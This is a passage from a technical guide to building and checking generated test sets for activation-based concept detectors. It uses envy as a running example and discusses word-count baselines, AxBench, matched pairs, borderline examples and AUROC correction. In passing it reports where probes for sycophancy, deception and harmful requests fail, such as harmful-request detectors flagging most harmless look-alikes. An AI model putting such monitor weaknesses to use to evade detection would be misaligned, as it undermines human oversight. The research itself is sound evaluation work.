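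A model that wrote none of the texts then labels each one without seeing the other half of its pair. The builder labels about 200 texts by hand to check the model's labels, and keeps the pairs whose labels are opposite and correct. If 15% of the pairs fail, 510 remain, or about 85 for each relationship. The builder then puts both versions of a situation in either the training set or the test set, so that no pair is split between them.

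The builder should count failures by attribute, since they are unlikely to be spread evenly. If half the barbed compliments fail and nearly all the confessions pass, the finished set will contain about twice as many confessions as barbed compliments. The builder should read the failed compliments, restore any that the model mislabelled, and generate replacements for the rest.

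## Checking whether word choice gives the label away

The plan for the envy set bans the words "envy" and "jealous", but other words can give the label away just as well. If "smile" appears in most of the envious texts and few of the others, a detector can score well by responding to that word. A simple check is to train a second classifier on word counts alone and compare its AUROC with the detector's. If the two scores are close, the test set can't show whether the detector responds to the concept or only to words that occur with it. The scores are close on AxBench, a widely used benchmark for concept detectors.

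### A classifier that counts words

Researchers call this classifier a bag of words, because it ignores word order. It gives every word a weight and adds up the weights of the words in a text:

score = b + Σ (weight of word × number of times it occurs)

Here b is a constant. Training sets the weights much as it does for a linear probe, but uses word counts instead of activations. Suppose training gives "smile" a weight of 1.2, "why" 0.7, "proud" −1.5 and everything else 0, and b is 0. Then "Why did she smile at him?" scores 1.9 and "I'm proud of her" scores −1.5, so the first gets the higher envy score, though it may be an idle question.

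A common refinement called TF-IDF multiplies each count by ln(N/n), where N is the number of texts in the set and n is the number that contain the word. A word that occurs in every text then gets zero weight, and a rare word gets a large one. The builder can also count two-word runs to pick up stock phrases, or short strings of letters to pick up word endings.

If the word classifier does badly, a detector that does well must be using something else, such as meaning, word order or a cue like length. If the word classifier also does well, the test can't show whether the detector is picking up envy itself or just the words that go with it.

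Some concepts also depend heavily on vocabulary in human writing. Toxic comments, for example, often contain swear words and slurs. A builder with some human-written texts can therefore run the word classifier on those too. If it scores 0.91 on generated examples of envy and 0.65 on human-written ones, the generator's vocabulary probably explains the difference.

A classifier based on word frequencies (TF-IDF) can score almost as well as a probe trained on activations. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) compares the two on responses that tell users what they want to hear. On responses from Gemma-3-12B, the TF-IDF classifier scored 0.97 for factual questions and 0.91 for opinions, which was 0.01 to 0.03 below the activation probe. On responses from Llama-3.1-8B, it scored 0.88 and 0.84, which was 0.03 to 0.08 below the probe.

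The comparison is more informative when the test texts come from a different source than the training texts. McKenzie and colleagues trained a TF-IDF classifier on their generated high-stakes examples and tested it on separate evaluation datasets. It did significantly worse than a probe trained on the same examples, which is good evidence that the probe had learned more than the generator's vocabulary.

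### How AxBench makes its examples

AxBench takes its concepts from descriptions that language models wrote for the features of sparse autoencoders. Typical ones are "references to rental services and associated equipment" and "terms related to root in mathematical contexts". Wu and colleagues tested two layers in each of two Gemma models, with 500 concepts per layer. Each concept has 144 training examples, half of them positive, and about 72 test examples. The examples are answers to instructions of the kind people give a chatbot, and there are three types:

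- **Positives.** GPT-4o-mini decides whether the concept belongs to text, code or maths. It then answers instructions from that genre and works the concept into each answer.
- **Ordinary negatives.** The Gemma model under study answers instructions from all three genres, with no mention of any concept in the prompt. The same negatives serve for every concept.
- **Hard negatives, in the test set only.** GPT-4o-mini lists words related to the concept, looks for an unrelated meaning of each word, and writes answers that use the word in that other sense. For mathematical roots, a hard negative might be about the roots of a tree.

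The prompt for positive examples already instructed GPT-4o-mini to avoid copying words from the concept's description if possible, and to include the concept even if this made the answer less coherent.

These are the mean AUROCs over the four layers:

| Method | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.942 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 |
| Prompting | 0.929 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen using the training labels | 0.917 |
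| Bag of words | 0.914 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen by its description | 0.695 |

Wu and colleagues write that the word classifier "leverages statistical biases inherent in LLM-generated data". It had only 72 positive examples per concept to learn those biases from, yet it ranked the positive example first in 91.4% of pairs.

Activations do add something. The word classifier misorders 8.6% of pairs and difference in means misorders 5.8%, so using activations removes about a third of the errors. But an AUROC of 0.942 sounds like strong evidence that a detector has found a concept inside a model, and a method with no access to the model gets most of the way there. At layer 31 of the larger model, the gap is only 0.009. At layer 20 of the smaller one, the word classifier beat prompting, 0.931 to 0.921. (Ties may hold prompting back a little, because the judge has only three ratings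 to choose from.)

The small gap also matters for new methods. Rumbelow (2026), in *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability*, grouped activations into regions without labels, then used AxBench's training labels to choose one region as the detector for each concept. At layer 20 of the smaller model, this method scored 0.937, which is close to difference in means (0.946) but also only 0.006 above the word classifier.

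An average over 500 concepts is precise enough to make a gap of that size meaningful, but a single concept's score is not. With 36 positives and 36 negatives, an AUROC of 0.94 has a standard error of about 0.03. Testing whether a detector beats word counts on one concept requires a much larger test set.

The word classifier's success may be due partly to the choice of concepts, and not only to the generated text. Wu and colleagues note that the process behind the concept descriptions often favours concepts tied to single tokens and misses abstract ones. For "references to rental services", recognising the words is almost the same as recognising the concept, so a strong word classifier would not indicate a fault in the examples. Envy and deception are less tied to particular words, and a high average on AxBench is weak evidence about either. Comparing the word classifier's scores on abstract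 and word-like concepts would help to separate the two explanations.

### Author and genre cues

In AxBench's training data, GPT-4o-mini wrote all the positives and Gemma wrote all the negatives. A detector could therefore learn to recognise GPT-4o-mini's style instead of the concept.

The hard negatives limit how much this can help, because GPT-4o-mini wrote those too. Suppose a detector responds only to the author, and half of the test negatives are hard. It ranks every positive above every ordinary negative and can only guess between positives and hard negatives:

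0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75

So a detector couldn't score 0.94 on such a concept from authorship alone. But the number of hard negatives varies, because they require words with a second meaning. The prompt instructs GPT-4o-mini to list no words for concepts that are too broad or vague. If a concept has no hard negatives, a detector that identified the author perfectly would score 1.

Genre is another cue. Only 15% of the instructions for ordinary negatives are about code, so if a concept belongs to code, a detector that merely recognises code gets

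0.85 × 1 + 0.15 × 0.5 = 0.925

against the ordinary negatives. The same is true of maths. For a text concept, where 70% of the ordinary negatives share the genre, the figure is 0.65. Between 28% and 37% of the concepts belong to code or maths, depending on the layer. (These are upper limits for each cue, since they assume a detector that never mistakes the genre.)

Models represent genre clearly. *Beyond Tokens in Language Models* (2025) describes probes that identified the genre of generated texts with a macro-F1 of 0.98. On the CORE corpus of web texts, which has more genres, the best probes reached 0.71.

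A builder can measure these cues by training one classifier to predict the author and another to predict the genre, then checking how well their outputs predict the concept label. The builder can check length the same way, without training a classifier.

### What holds up on other texts

AxBench's ranking of methods could be right even if its scores are too high, because it tests every method on the same examples. Wu and colleagues found that the ranking hardly changed when they added 3,600 negatives per concept, which made positives about 1% of the test set. This shows that the ranking holds when positives are rare, but not that it holds on text written by people.

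No one seems to have published a test of AxBench's own concepts on human-written text. The nearest substitute is a benchmark of 17 other concepts in real passages, which Agarwal (2026), in *PoolBench*, built from 20 public datasets. Difference in means averaged 0.737 over 19 ways of combining token vectors, and 0.770 with a plain average of the vectors. The drop from 0.942 isn't a clean measure of what generated text adds, since the concepts and models differ and most passages are longer, at 300 to 500 tokens. The differences between concepts are more revealing:

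| Where the negatives come from | Concepts | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| A different source from the positives | Bureaucratic language, code documentation, depression | 0.94–0.95 |
| The same sources, other passages | Toxicity, deference, sentiment in film reviews | 0.70–0.90 |
| The same passages, rewritten | Frustration, conditional statements | 0.70–0.90 |
| The same passages, rewritten | Causation, contrast, hedging, legal formality | 0.39–0.41 |

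The examples of bureaucratic language are summaries and texts of US bills, and the negatives are Yelp reviews. A detector of restaurants would do very well on that test. Agarwal reasons that using separate sources stops a probe from learning the source, but when one source supplies all the positives and another all the negatives, the source predicts the label perfectly. So human-written text can have the same problem as AxBench's two authors. (The pattern has exceptions. Numerical precision scored between 0.70 and 0.90 despite different sources. Planning scored 0.96 with the same sources, but its negatives exclude passages with planning keywords, which is a cue in itself.)

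The scores of about 0.4 are worse than chance. The way cross-validation treats pairs is a more likely explanation than Agarwal's conclusion that the models don't represent these concepts well at the chosen layers. The negatives for hedging are passages with words like "may" removed or replaced, so word counts alone should separate the two groups fairly well. But if a positive is held out while its rewritten negative stays in the training set, that negative is part of the negative average. Subtracting the average lowers the score of passages that resemble the rewritten negative, especially the held-out positive. When the concept's own signal is weak, this can push positives below negatives. Keeping both members of a pair in the same fold prevents this.

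Evidence on how the methods rank is mixed. Difference in means and logistic regression score similarly in *PoolBench*, at 0.737 and 0.731. But in *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026), a linear probe beat reading vectors, which the paper calls concept vectors, in all twelve comparisons on sentences about environmental, social and governance matters. On two of the three topics, the vectors were also less accurate than a baseline built on ordinary text embeddings.

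*Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) describes another large evaluation, with 113 text classification tasks, in which sparse autoencoders did worse than simple baselines. AxBench ranked them the same way, though their score of 0.695 there probably reflects the feature descriptions as much as the autoencoders. Choosing features with the training labels raised the score to 0.917.

Two later papers make a similar case for steering (changing a model's activations so that its output expresses a concept), though neither retested detection. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) reports that steering scores on AxBench nearly tripled after better feature selection. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, relabelled features using the tags that people put on Stack Exchange posts. Their steering also got much better, but was still worse than prompting.

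### Hard negatives and matched pairs

AxBench's hard negatives test whether a detector can tell two meanings of a word apart. This is useful for a word like "roots", which has several meanings, but a detector of envy has to distinguish it from admiration, disappointment and ordinary dislike, none of which is another meaning of "envy". The positive examples have a separate problem, because the prompts instruct the model to include the concept but never to make it subtle.

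*SAEScientist-Bench* (2026) uses a broader kind of hard negative. When the concept is Portuguese text, for example, the hard negatives discuss Portuguese in English. Each test set also includes unrelated texts. The two types of negatives are worth scoring separately, because a high score on unrelated texts can hide a low one on hard negatives.

Matched pairs give every positive its own hard negative. Schwarz (2026), in *The Entanglement Wall*, tested detectors of harmful requests on such pairs. Each pair contains a request for help with something harmful and a request for legitimate work on the same topic, in a similar form. For instance, a request to analyse a malicious program during an authorised investigation uses much the same vocabulary as a request to adapt it for an attack. Language models drafted the pairs, and Schwarz reviewed each one by hand.

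The detectors learned from 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones from two existing datasets. Schwarz then tested them on a broad set of harmful and harmless requests, and on 70 matched pairs:

| Detector | AUROC, broad set | AUROC, matched pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means, five models | 0.996–0.999 | 0.701–0.860 |
| TF-IDF on words or letter strings | 0.976–0.987 | 0.535–0.567 |

On the broad set, the word classifiers and the activation detectors were both nearly perfect, so a builder would have little reason to think that activations matter. On the matched pairs, the word classifiers fell close to chance while the activation detectors stayed well above it. The activations therefore contained more than vocabulary, but the broad test greatly overstated how well the detectors would work on requests about the same topic.

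The detectors did worse at a fixed threshold than their AUROCs would suggest. Schwarz set each threshold to catch about 95% of harmful requests in the original data. On the matched pairs, the detectors still caught 94% to 100% of the harmful requests, but they also flagged 69% to 99% of the harmless ones. The detector on Llama flagged 69 of the 70 harmless requests.

Training on matched pairs recovered the distinction in all three models Schwarz tried it on. The activations therefore contained the information, but the detectors had not learned to use it because they could classify the original training examples without it.

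### Repairs and what filtering costs

**A ban on the concept's name should be checked with a program.** AxBench shows that telling the model in the prompt to avoid the name isn't enough. *AutoLexSteer* (2026), a method for generating contrasting examples for steering, uses fixed rules to reject examples that contain a target word or another form of it, vague fillers such as "thing", and pairs whose two sides differ in length by more than two tokens. These rules removed about 18% of 500 candidates.

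Even a strict ban on naming the concept leaves other clues. The probe on Abdelwahab and colleagues' ambition texts, for example, predicted most labels from word choice alone. A ban also makes the set less realistic, because envious people do write "I'm so jealous". An alternative is to allow such words in both classes, so that some negative examples contain sentences like "I'm not jealous, I'm just tired".

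**The same generator should write both classes, in the same genres.** AxBench could have avoided its author cue by having GPT-4o-mini write the ordinary negatives too, at a slightly higher cost.

It helps to write minimal pairs, which differ only in whether the concept is present, such as the paired templates for envy. Making a pair by deleting "perhaps" from a passage keeps the topic the same, but makes that word a perfect clue to the label. It is better to change the situation or the writer's attitude, and then run the word classifier on the finished pairs.

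**The builder can filter out texts that are easy for a word classifier.** This involves splitting the set into parts, predicting each part's labels with a word classifier trained on the other parts, and removing the texts that the classifier labels correctly with the most confidence. Filtering makes the test harder, but it can do so in the wrong way.

A high share of the remaining texts will be mislabelled. Suppose 30 of 1,000 texts have the wrong label, and the word classifier predicts the true label 85% of the time. If the builder removes every text on which the classifier agrees with the given label, about 146 of the 970 correctly labelled texts remain, along with 26 of the 30 mislabelled ones. The error rate rises from 3% to 15%, and a good detector will appear to fail on every mislabelled text.

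Filtering can also reverse a clue instead of removing it. If the builder discards only the envious texts that contain "smile", the word becomes a sign that envy is absent. The builder should therefore train a new word classifier after filtering. The old one will score badly on the remaining texts only because the builder kept the ones it got wrong.

Filtering also removes many plain cases, though some real envy is expressed plainly. The builder can instead keep the easy texts in the test set and report a second score on the texts that the word classifier got wrong, after checking those labels by hand. When one word causes much of the problem, generating more negatives that contain it is usually better than removing positives.

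## Including subtle and borderline examples

Removing telltale words from an example doesn't make it subtle. "Every photo of her holiday made me sick with wanting it" contains neither "envy" nor "jealous", but the envy is obvious. A builder who wants subtler examples, such as barbed compliments and half-hidden resentment, has to ask for them and then check the output, because models follow requests for a particular strength or difficulty only loosely.

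### Why requests return obvious examples

When a model is asked only for "a text that expresses envy," the safest way to comply is to make the envy unmistakable. Some prompts, such as the one Abdelwahab and colleagues used, even require the concept to be obvious.

Quality checks can then remove many of the subtle texts that do appear, since a judge model may reject more barbed compliments than confessions of envy. Yes/no labels also reduce the number of borderline examples, because a slightly envious text has to count as either envious or not envious, and many dataset builders would rather drop it than choose.

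### Typicality and graded membership

Psychologists have studied a similar pattern in people. According to prototype theory, people judge whether something belongs to a category by its similarity to a central example, the prototype. A robin is closer to most English speakers' prototype of a bird than a penguin is, though both are birds.

Hampton (2007), in *Typicality, Graded Membership, and Vagueness*, explains how both can be true. In his model, typicality and degree of membership both depend on similarity to the prototype, but in different ways. Typicality keeps rising with similarity. Membership, measured as the share of people who say the item belongs, stays near 0, climbs through a borderline region and levels off near 1. Hampton draws this climb as a cumulative normal curve:

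| Similarity, in standard deviations from the midpoint | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share who say "yes" | 2% | 16% | 50% | 84% | 98% | Over 99.9% |

Between 2 and 4, an item becomes much more typical while its membership hardly changes. The model closely fits people's judgements of 482 items in 17 categories.

Those judgements come from an experiment by McCloskey and Glucksberg in *Natural categories* (1978). Thirty students decided in two sessions whether items belonged to categories. They agreed that a chair is furniture and a cucumber isn't. On items such as bookends, they disagreed with each other and often changed their answers between sessions.

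A generator that writes only typical examples of envy leaves out both subtle and borderline ones, which need different treatment. A barbed compliment is a subtle example, but nearly everyone would accept it as envy, so it can be labelled as an ordinary positive. A man who keeps asking what his neighbour's car cost is a borderline case, and his questions may have no single correct label.

For some concepts, the most typical example is also the most extreme. Hampton's example is a bully, who becomes more typical the more aggressive they are. If envy works the same way, asking for a typical example of envy will tend to produce an extreme one, even if most real envy is mild.

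### Valid questions that are too easy

The best direct comparison of generated and human-written tests comes from reading comprehension. In *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025) recreated parts of two human-written benchmarks: CondaQA, which tests reasoning about negation, and DROP, which tests reasoning about quantities. GPT-4-Turbo wrote new questions about the benchmarks' Wikipedia passages and made small edits to the passages or questions.

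Getting valid questions took several rounds of prompt revision. In the final version, the model wrote eight questions per passage, and further model calls checked them until one passed. One researcher then reviewed samples from each dataset and judged 73% of the CondaQA questions and 89% of the DROP questions to be valid.

Sixteen language-processing researchers compared generated and human-written items without knowing which was which. They judged 64.5% of the generated CondaQA questions valid, compared with 58.1% of the human-written ones, and generally preferred the generated items. Gill and colleagues think this is because the generated items were simpler and followed the guidelines more closely.

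They then gave both versions to five models, using only generated items that had passed a validity check and on which at least two of three people gave the same answer. CondaQA scores are accuracy, and DROP scores are F1 on the words of the answer:

| Model | CondaQA, human | CondaQA, generated | DROP, human | DROP, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 76.7 | 79.7 | 59.3 | 81.8 |
| GPT-4o | 69.8 | 84.1 | 61.7 | 84.8 |
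| o3-mini | 72.4 | 83.1 | 74.3 | 90.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 81.0 | 81.4 | 50.5 | 74.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 70.7 | 76.3 | 57.9 | 75.8 |

Every model did better on the generated questions, by an average of 7 points on CondaQA and 21 on DROP. The main exception was Llama's drop from 51.2% to 36.4% on a stricter CondaQA measure, which requires correct answers about all four versions of a passage. GPT-4o moved from last place to first on CondaQA, although the samples were small enough that some of the reordering could be chance. The order stayed the same on DROP.

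Gill and colleagues leave open whether their step-by-step prompts and checks made the questions more valid but also easier. The same trade-off could arise with a concept dataset. Raters who check whether each text fits the definition won't notice that the whole set is too easy, and may even prefer easy examples.

### Measuring how easily a classifier learns each text

Lago, Ezquerro and Vilares (2026), in *Synthetic Data Characterization via Training Dynamics*, measured difficulty one text at a time. They trained a classifier on a dataset and recorded the probability it gave to each text's own label as training went on. Confidence is the average of those probabilities, and variability is their standard deviation. With four recordings, three invented texts might look like this:

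| Probability of the given label | Confidence | Variability | Region |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90, 0.95, 0.95, 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.04 | Easy |
| 0.20, 0.80, 0.30, 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.25 | Ambiguous |
| 0.10, 0.15, 0.10, 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.04 | Hard |

A text can be hard to classify because it is subtle or because its label is wrong, so the builder still has to read the hard ones.

One study used six open models with 4 to 27 billion parameters to imitate several human datasets, including film reviews labelled for sentiment and tweets labelled for emotions. For both, most of the generated sets were easier to learn than the human originals. The largest model, Gemma 27B, produced a realistic mix of easy, ambiguous and hard reviews, but no hard examples for the emotion task.

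They also tried prompting for harder texts. One version of the prompt included human examples marked as easy, ambiguous and hard, and another also told the model to write only ambiguous texts. Neither had a consistent effect. When the prompt asked for only ambiguous texts, variability rose slightly for five of the six generators on film reviews, but on tweets it rose for some and fell for others.

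The prompt's wording may partly explain the problem. The prompt called for texts that were "challenging for the model but not impossible to classify correctly", without describing what makes a review ambiguous, and it also specified the label, such as "very positive". A request for a compliment that hints at the speaker's own bad luck gives a generator more specific guidance.

Some generated texts also nearly copied each other or the human texts. Lago and colleagues filtered out texts with an estimated Jaccard similarity above 0.4, a threshold strict enough to remove the forced-smile examples. They often had to generate 3 to 25 times as many texts as the human sets contained, partly because sampling had to be less random for the grammar tasks. A builder who wants 100 subtle texts can therefore expect to generate several hundred.

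### Does generated data work worse for subjective concepts?

People disagree more about whether a text shows humour or envy than about whether an article is about sport. In *Synthetic Data Generation with Large Language Models for Text Classification*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2023) tested whether generated training data is less useful for such subjective tasks. Crowd workers ranked ten tasks by subjectivity, comparing two at a time. GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote 3,000 texts per label, with or without real examples in the prompt. The researchers trained classifiers on these texts and tested them on real ones.

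The table shows macro-F1 for six of the tasks, from least to most subjective. Agreement is measured by Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and about 0 when they agree no more often than they would by chance.

| Task | Agreement | Real training data | Generated, no examples | Generated, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topic | 0.51 | 95.3% | 89.3% | 91.5% |
| Film review sentiment | 0.19 | 87.6% | 81.2% | 81.1% |
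| Spam | 0.27 | 97.2% | 93.8% | 94.3% |
| Irony in tweets | 0.03 | 72.2% | 63.4% | 81.5% |
| Sarcasm in headlines | 0.01 | 89.9% | 51.1% | 63.6% |
| Humour | 0.06 | 97.0% | 56.0% | 86.9% |

On the six most subjective tasks, training on texts generated without examples lowered macro-F1 by an average of 27.4 points. The losses on the other four were between 3 and 7 points. Within most tasks, classifiers trained on generated data also did better on texts whose labels people agreed on. Classifiers trained on real data did too, but the difference was usually smaller.

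The humour and sarcasm results may exaggerate the effect of subjectivity. Raters barely agreed on what was funny, yet a classifier trained on real data scored 97%. The classifier probably used some other consistent difference between the two classes, such as the source of the texts, which a generator without access to the dataset couldn't reproduce. This would also explain why adding a few real examples to the prompt raised the humour score by 31 points.

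Newer studies also find large differences between tasks, but none isolates subjectivity as the cause. *Better as Generators Than Classifiers* (2026) reports that generated training data helped much less with sentiment than with identifying topics or users' intentions. But it compares the trained classifiers with the generator's own answers, and attributes the difference to how easy sentiment is and how often it appears in pretraining data. *Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk* (2025) covers real texts that a model labelled. The loss from using those labels grew with the complexity of the task. One of the largest losses was in sorting products into categories, a task that involves little subjectivity, where accuracy fell from 96% to 66%.

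Lago and colleagues' results also suggest that subjectivity isn't the only cause. On film reviews, their best generated set gave 44% accuracy, compared with 58% for human data. The gap was far larger for sentence parsing, a technical task with fairly strict rules, where the scores were 36% and 93%. A builder can expect trouble when using generated data for a subjective concept, but it may also be inadequate for an objective one.

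### Asking for a level of intensity

One way to get subtle examples is to ask the model to express the concept at a level from 1 to 5. *SAC* (2025), a method for controlling personality traits in model output, uses such a scale, where 1 is a weak expression of a trait and 5 is a highly pronounced one. However, a model asked for level 5 may produce text that readers would rate a 3.

In *You Can't Prefer Emotions You Don't Sample*, Kim and Khalid (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B to reply with a requested emotional tone, and another model rated the replies. Tone was specified on scales from −1 to 1 for valence (how pleasant the emotion is) and arousal (how energetic it is). The slope of achieved against requested tone was 0.26 for valence and 0.13 for arousal, where an exact match would give 1. Requests for a valence of 1 produced replies rated at about 0.19.

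Requested and achieved valence still correlated at 0.94, so the replies were mostly in the right order, but their valence varied less than requested. Training on more extreme requests and a more varied pool of replies raised the valence slope to 0.40. A model rated the replies, with no human raters, and it was fairly poor at judging arousal, so the valence figures are more reliable than the arousal figures.

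How strongly an example expresses a concept is separate from how obvious the concept is. "I'm a little envious of her garden" expresses mild envy openly, while a man who says nothing and poisons the garden is intensely envious without naming it. A generated set can lack both hidden envy and intense envy, so the builder should vary strength and openness separately.

The wording of the levels also matters. Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Smooth Control of Attribute Intensity in Text Generation with LLMs*, asked models for ten levels of qualities such as anger, happiness and formality. Using one list of adverbs for every quality, from "extremely not" to "extremely", doubled GPT-4's error for anger and nearly quadrupled it for happiness, compared with using descriptions chosen for each quality and model. The best descriptions for one model worked badly for others.

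To measure intensity, Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4 choose the stronger of two texts many times, then converted the choices into Elo ratings, the system used in chess. Human choices closely matched the ratings. "I'm quite upset about this" falls in a group with an average rating of 1572, and "I won't tolerate this madness!" in one with an average of 2134. Neighbouring levels are about 140 points apart, and the Elo formula gives the probability that a judge picks the higher one:

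1 / (1 + 10^(−140/400)) ≈ 0.69

Five levels over the same range would be about 320 points apart, which raises the probability to 0.86, so ten levels are more than most builders need. Comparisons also can't establish whether a concept is present. For example, the lowest level of anger includes a sentence that isn't angry, "Let's work on this issue together".

### Envy at five levels

Since models keep the order of levels better than their size, it makes sense to request all the levels in one call and describe each by what the person does. Nobody seems to have tested this combination on concept datasets. For example, suppose Ruth has been writing a novel for ten years and her friend Nadia has just sold one. The prompt asks for six messages from Ruth to her sister and bans the words "envy" and "jealous":

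| Level | What the prompt asks for | Message |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Ruth is simply pleased | "Nadia sold her novel! I cried when she rang. Mine can wait, tonight is hers." |
| 1 | A trace that a reader could miss | "Nadia sold her novel. Good for her. Anyway, how's your knee?" |
| 2 | Praise that takes something back | "Nadia sold her novel. Lovely news. It helps to have a husband who pays the rent." |
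| 3 | Envy that Ruth hides from Nadia | "Nadia sold her novel. I said all the right things, then went home and couldn't look at mine." |
| 4 | Open resentment | "Nadia sold her novel. Ten years I've been at this and she wrote hers in a summer. I've stopped answering her calls." |
| 5 | Envy that turns into ill will | "Nadia sold her novel and I can't bear it. It should have been me. I hope nobody buys it." |

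The level 0 message is a hard negative because the situation could provoke envy but Ruth feels none. A set also needs other near misses, such as a message in which Ruth is angry that Nadia used her plot without asking.

Two further requests cover cases that this scale leaves out. In a mixed case, envy appears alongside another feeling, as when Ruth is proud of Nadia but can't finish reading her book. In an incidental case, envy takes up a small part of a text about something else, such as one sentence in a long email about a broken boiler. Incidental cases are hard for detectors that average the token vectors. If the tokens in one envious sentence score 10 and those in 19 other sentences of the same length score 0, the average is 0.5.

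For concepts that depend on facts, the builder can vary the intensity by changing a single number. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) found directions for emotions in the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5. In one test that Anthropic describes, a user reports taking a dose of Tylenol and asks for advice. Only the size of the dose changes between prompts, up to life-threatening levels, so a detector can't rely on emotional vocabulary to tell them apart. Hong's *Reproduction Report (Part 1)* (2026) found that emotion directions in Llama 3.1 8B also respond to changes in numbers.

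### Rating a sample and keeping the spread

The level in the prompt is a request, so people have to supply the label. The builder can have five people rate a sample of texts from 0 (no envy) to 5, without seeing the requested level, and keep all five ratings. These invented ratings are for three of Ruth's messages and the man who asked about the neighbour's car:

| Text | Ratings | Mean | Raters who see envy |
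|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth, level 1 | 0, 0, 0, 1, 2 | 0.6 | 2 of 5 |
| Ruth, level 2 | 1, 1, 2, 2, 2 | 1.6 | 5 of 5 |
| Ruth, level 3 | 2, 2, 2, 3, 3 | 2.4 | 5 of 5 |
| The neighbour's car | 0, 0, 3, 4, 5 | 2.4 | 3 of 5 |

The last two texts have the same mean rating, but everyone sees envy in Ruth's message, while people disagree about whether the text about the car shows it. A builder who kept only the means, or used a single model's rating, couldn't tell a subtle case from a disputed one.

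One workable rule is to count a text as agreed if at least four of the five raters give the same answer about whether envy is present. A threshold of two out of three wouldn't work, because at least two of three people always agree on a yes/no question. Even four out of five is lenient, because if readers in general are evenly split on a text, five raters will reach that level of agreement by chance 37.5% of the time. Requiring eight out of ten lowers this to 11%.

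The cost of human ratings depends mostly on how long each judgement takes. Li and colleagues paid crowd workers $1.20 for 20 labels, so five ratings for each of 200 texts would cost $60 at that rate. Gill and colleagues paid about $1.40 for each answer to a reading question, and at that rate the same ratings would cost about $1,400. A model can rate the remaining texts if its ratings match the human ones on these 200, including on the subtle texts.

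Before accepting a text as disputed, the builder should ask a few raters for their reasons. If they disagree about "So jealous of your holiday!" because some count friendly envy and others don't, the definition should say whether friendly envy counts. That may resolve the disagreement.

### Are borderline labels just noise?

Many builders remove borderline texts because they don't trust the labels, as McKenzie and colleagues did with texts in the middle of their stakes scale. The concern is reasonable. When Lago and colleagues trained a classifier on only the third of the human-written film reviews it had most often misclassified, its accuracy was 30%, compared with 54% for a random third. Some of those reviews may be mislabelled, and a classifier trained only on hard cases learns little about ordinary ones.

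Disputed texts can also lower a good detector's measured accuracy. Suppose readers agree on the labels for 400 texts in a test but split 60 to 40 on each of the other 100, and one randomly chosen reader labels each disputed text. No detector can have an expected accuracy above 60% on those 100 texts. A detector that is 95% accurate on the other 400 therefore has an expected overall accuracy of at most (380 + 60) / 500 = 88%.

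The main score should still include subtle texts that people agree about. All five raters saw envy in Ruth's remark about the husband who pays the rent, so a detector that misses it has made a mistake. Removing every text with a middling rating hides such mistakes.

Disputed texts need labels that reflect the dispute. In training, the builder can replace the yes/no label with the share of raters who saw the concept, q. If the probe gives a probability p, its loss on that text is:

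loss = −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p)

This loss is smallest when p = q. With q = 0.4, the probe is penalised for being certain either way, and training on the text no longer pushes it towards the majority's label. Li and colleagues similarly question whether, in testing, the majority's label is the only correct one when people can't reach a consensus.

The builder can report a separate AUROC for the agreed positives at each level, assigning levels by the mean human rating rather than by the level requested in the prompt. Every level should use the same negatives, so that differences between the scores come from the positives. A detector might score 0.99 on texts rated 4 or 5 and 0.75 on those rated 1 or 2, which would matter a great deal to someone monitoring polite conversations.

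For disputed texts, the builder can compare the detector's average probability with the average share of raters who saw the concept. If about half the raters see envy in a group of texts but the detector gives those texts an average probability of 0.97, the detector is far too confident. Scores that are too high on some texts and too low on others can cancel out in the average, so the builder should also check whether texts get higher scores when more raters see envy in them.

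## Estimating how far a generated test set overstates accuracy

If a detector has an AUROC of 0.99 on obvious envy and 0.75 on subtle envy, its overall AUROC depends on the proportion of each in the test set, and a generated set usually contains too many obvious examples. A builder who knows roughly how common subtle envy is in real text can correct for this by weighting the two scores to match. Weighting can't correct for other differences between generated and real text. To measure their effect, the builder has to test the detector on several sets, each closer to the text it will be used on, and record how much the score drops each time.

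### Correcting for the mix of examples

As with office envy and other kinds, the overall AUROC is a weighted average of the scores on obvious and subtle positives, provided both share the same negatives. With a share s of obvious positives:

AUROC = 0.99s + 0.75(1 − s)

| Share of obvious positives | 100% | 95% | 80% | 50% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall AUROC | 0.990 | 0.978 | 0.942 | 0.870 | 0.798 |

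This detector would score 0.978 on a generated set with 95% obvious cases. If half of the envy in real text is subtle, it would score 0.87 on that text, even if it handles each type as well as before.

The mix of negatives matters in the same way. Suppose the generated negatives are all ordinary texts, and that against hard negatives the detector scores only 0.90 on obvious envy and 0.60 on subtle envy. If a fifth of real negatives are hard, each combination counts in proportion to how often it occurs:

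0.5 × 0.8 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.846

To find the weights, the builder can have people rate how obvious each example is in a random sample of real positives. Without such a sample, reporting the score for several plausible mixes is better than picking one.

The generated set may leave out some kinds of real positives, so it can't be used to measure how well the detector scores on them. The builder can still work out a range for the overall AUROC. Suppose 20% of real positives fit none of the listed kinds and the detector scores 0.87 on the rest. The overall AUROC is then about 0.90 if the detector ranks the missing kinds perfectly, and about 0.80 if it ranks them at random. It could be even lower, because a detector can do worse than chance on an unfamiliar kind. The generic deception probe that Natarajan and colleagues tested scored 0.374 on one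 of their ten datasets.

### False alarms when the concept is rare

Someone who has to read every flagged message cares most about precision, the share of flagged texts that really express the concept. Precision depends on the true-positive rate T, the false-positive rate F and the share of texts that are positive, π:

precision = πT / (πT + (1 − π)F)

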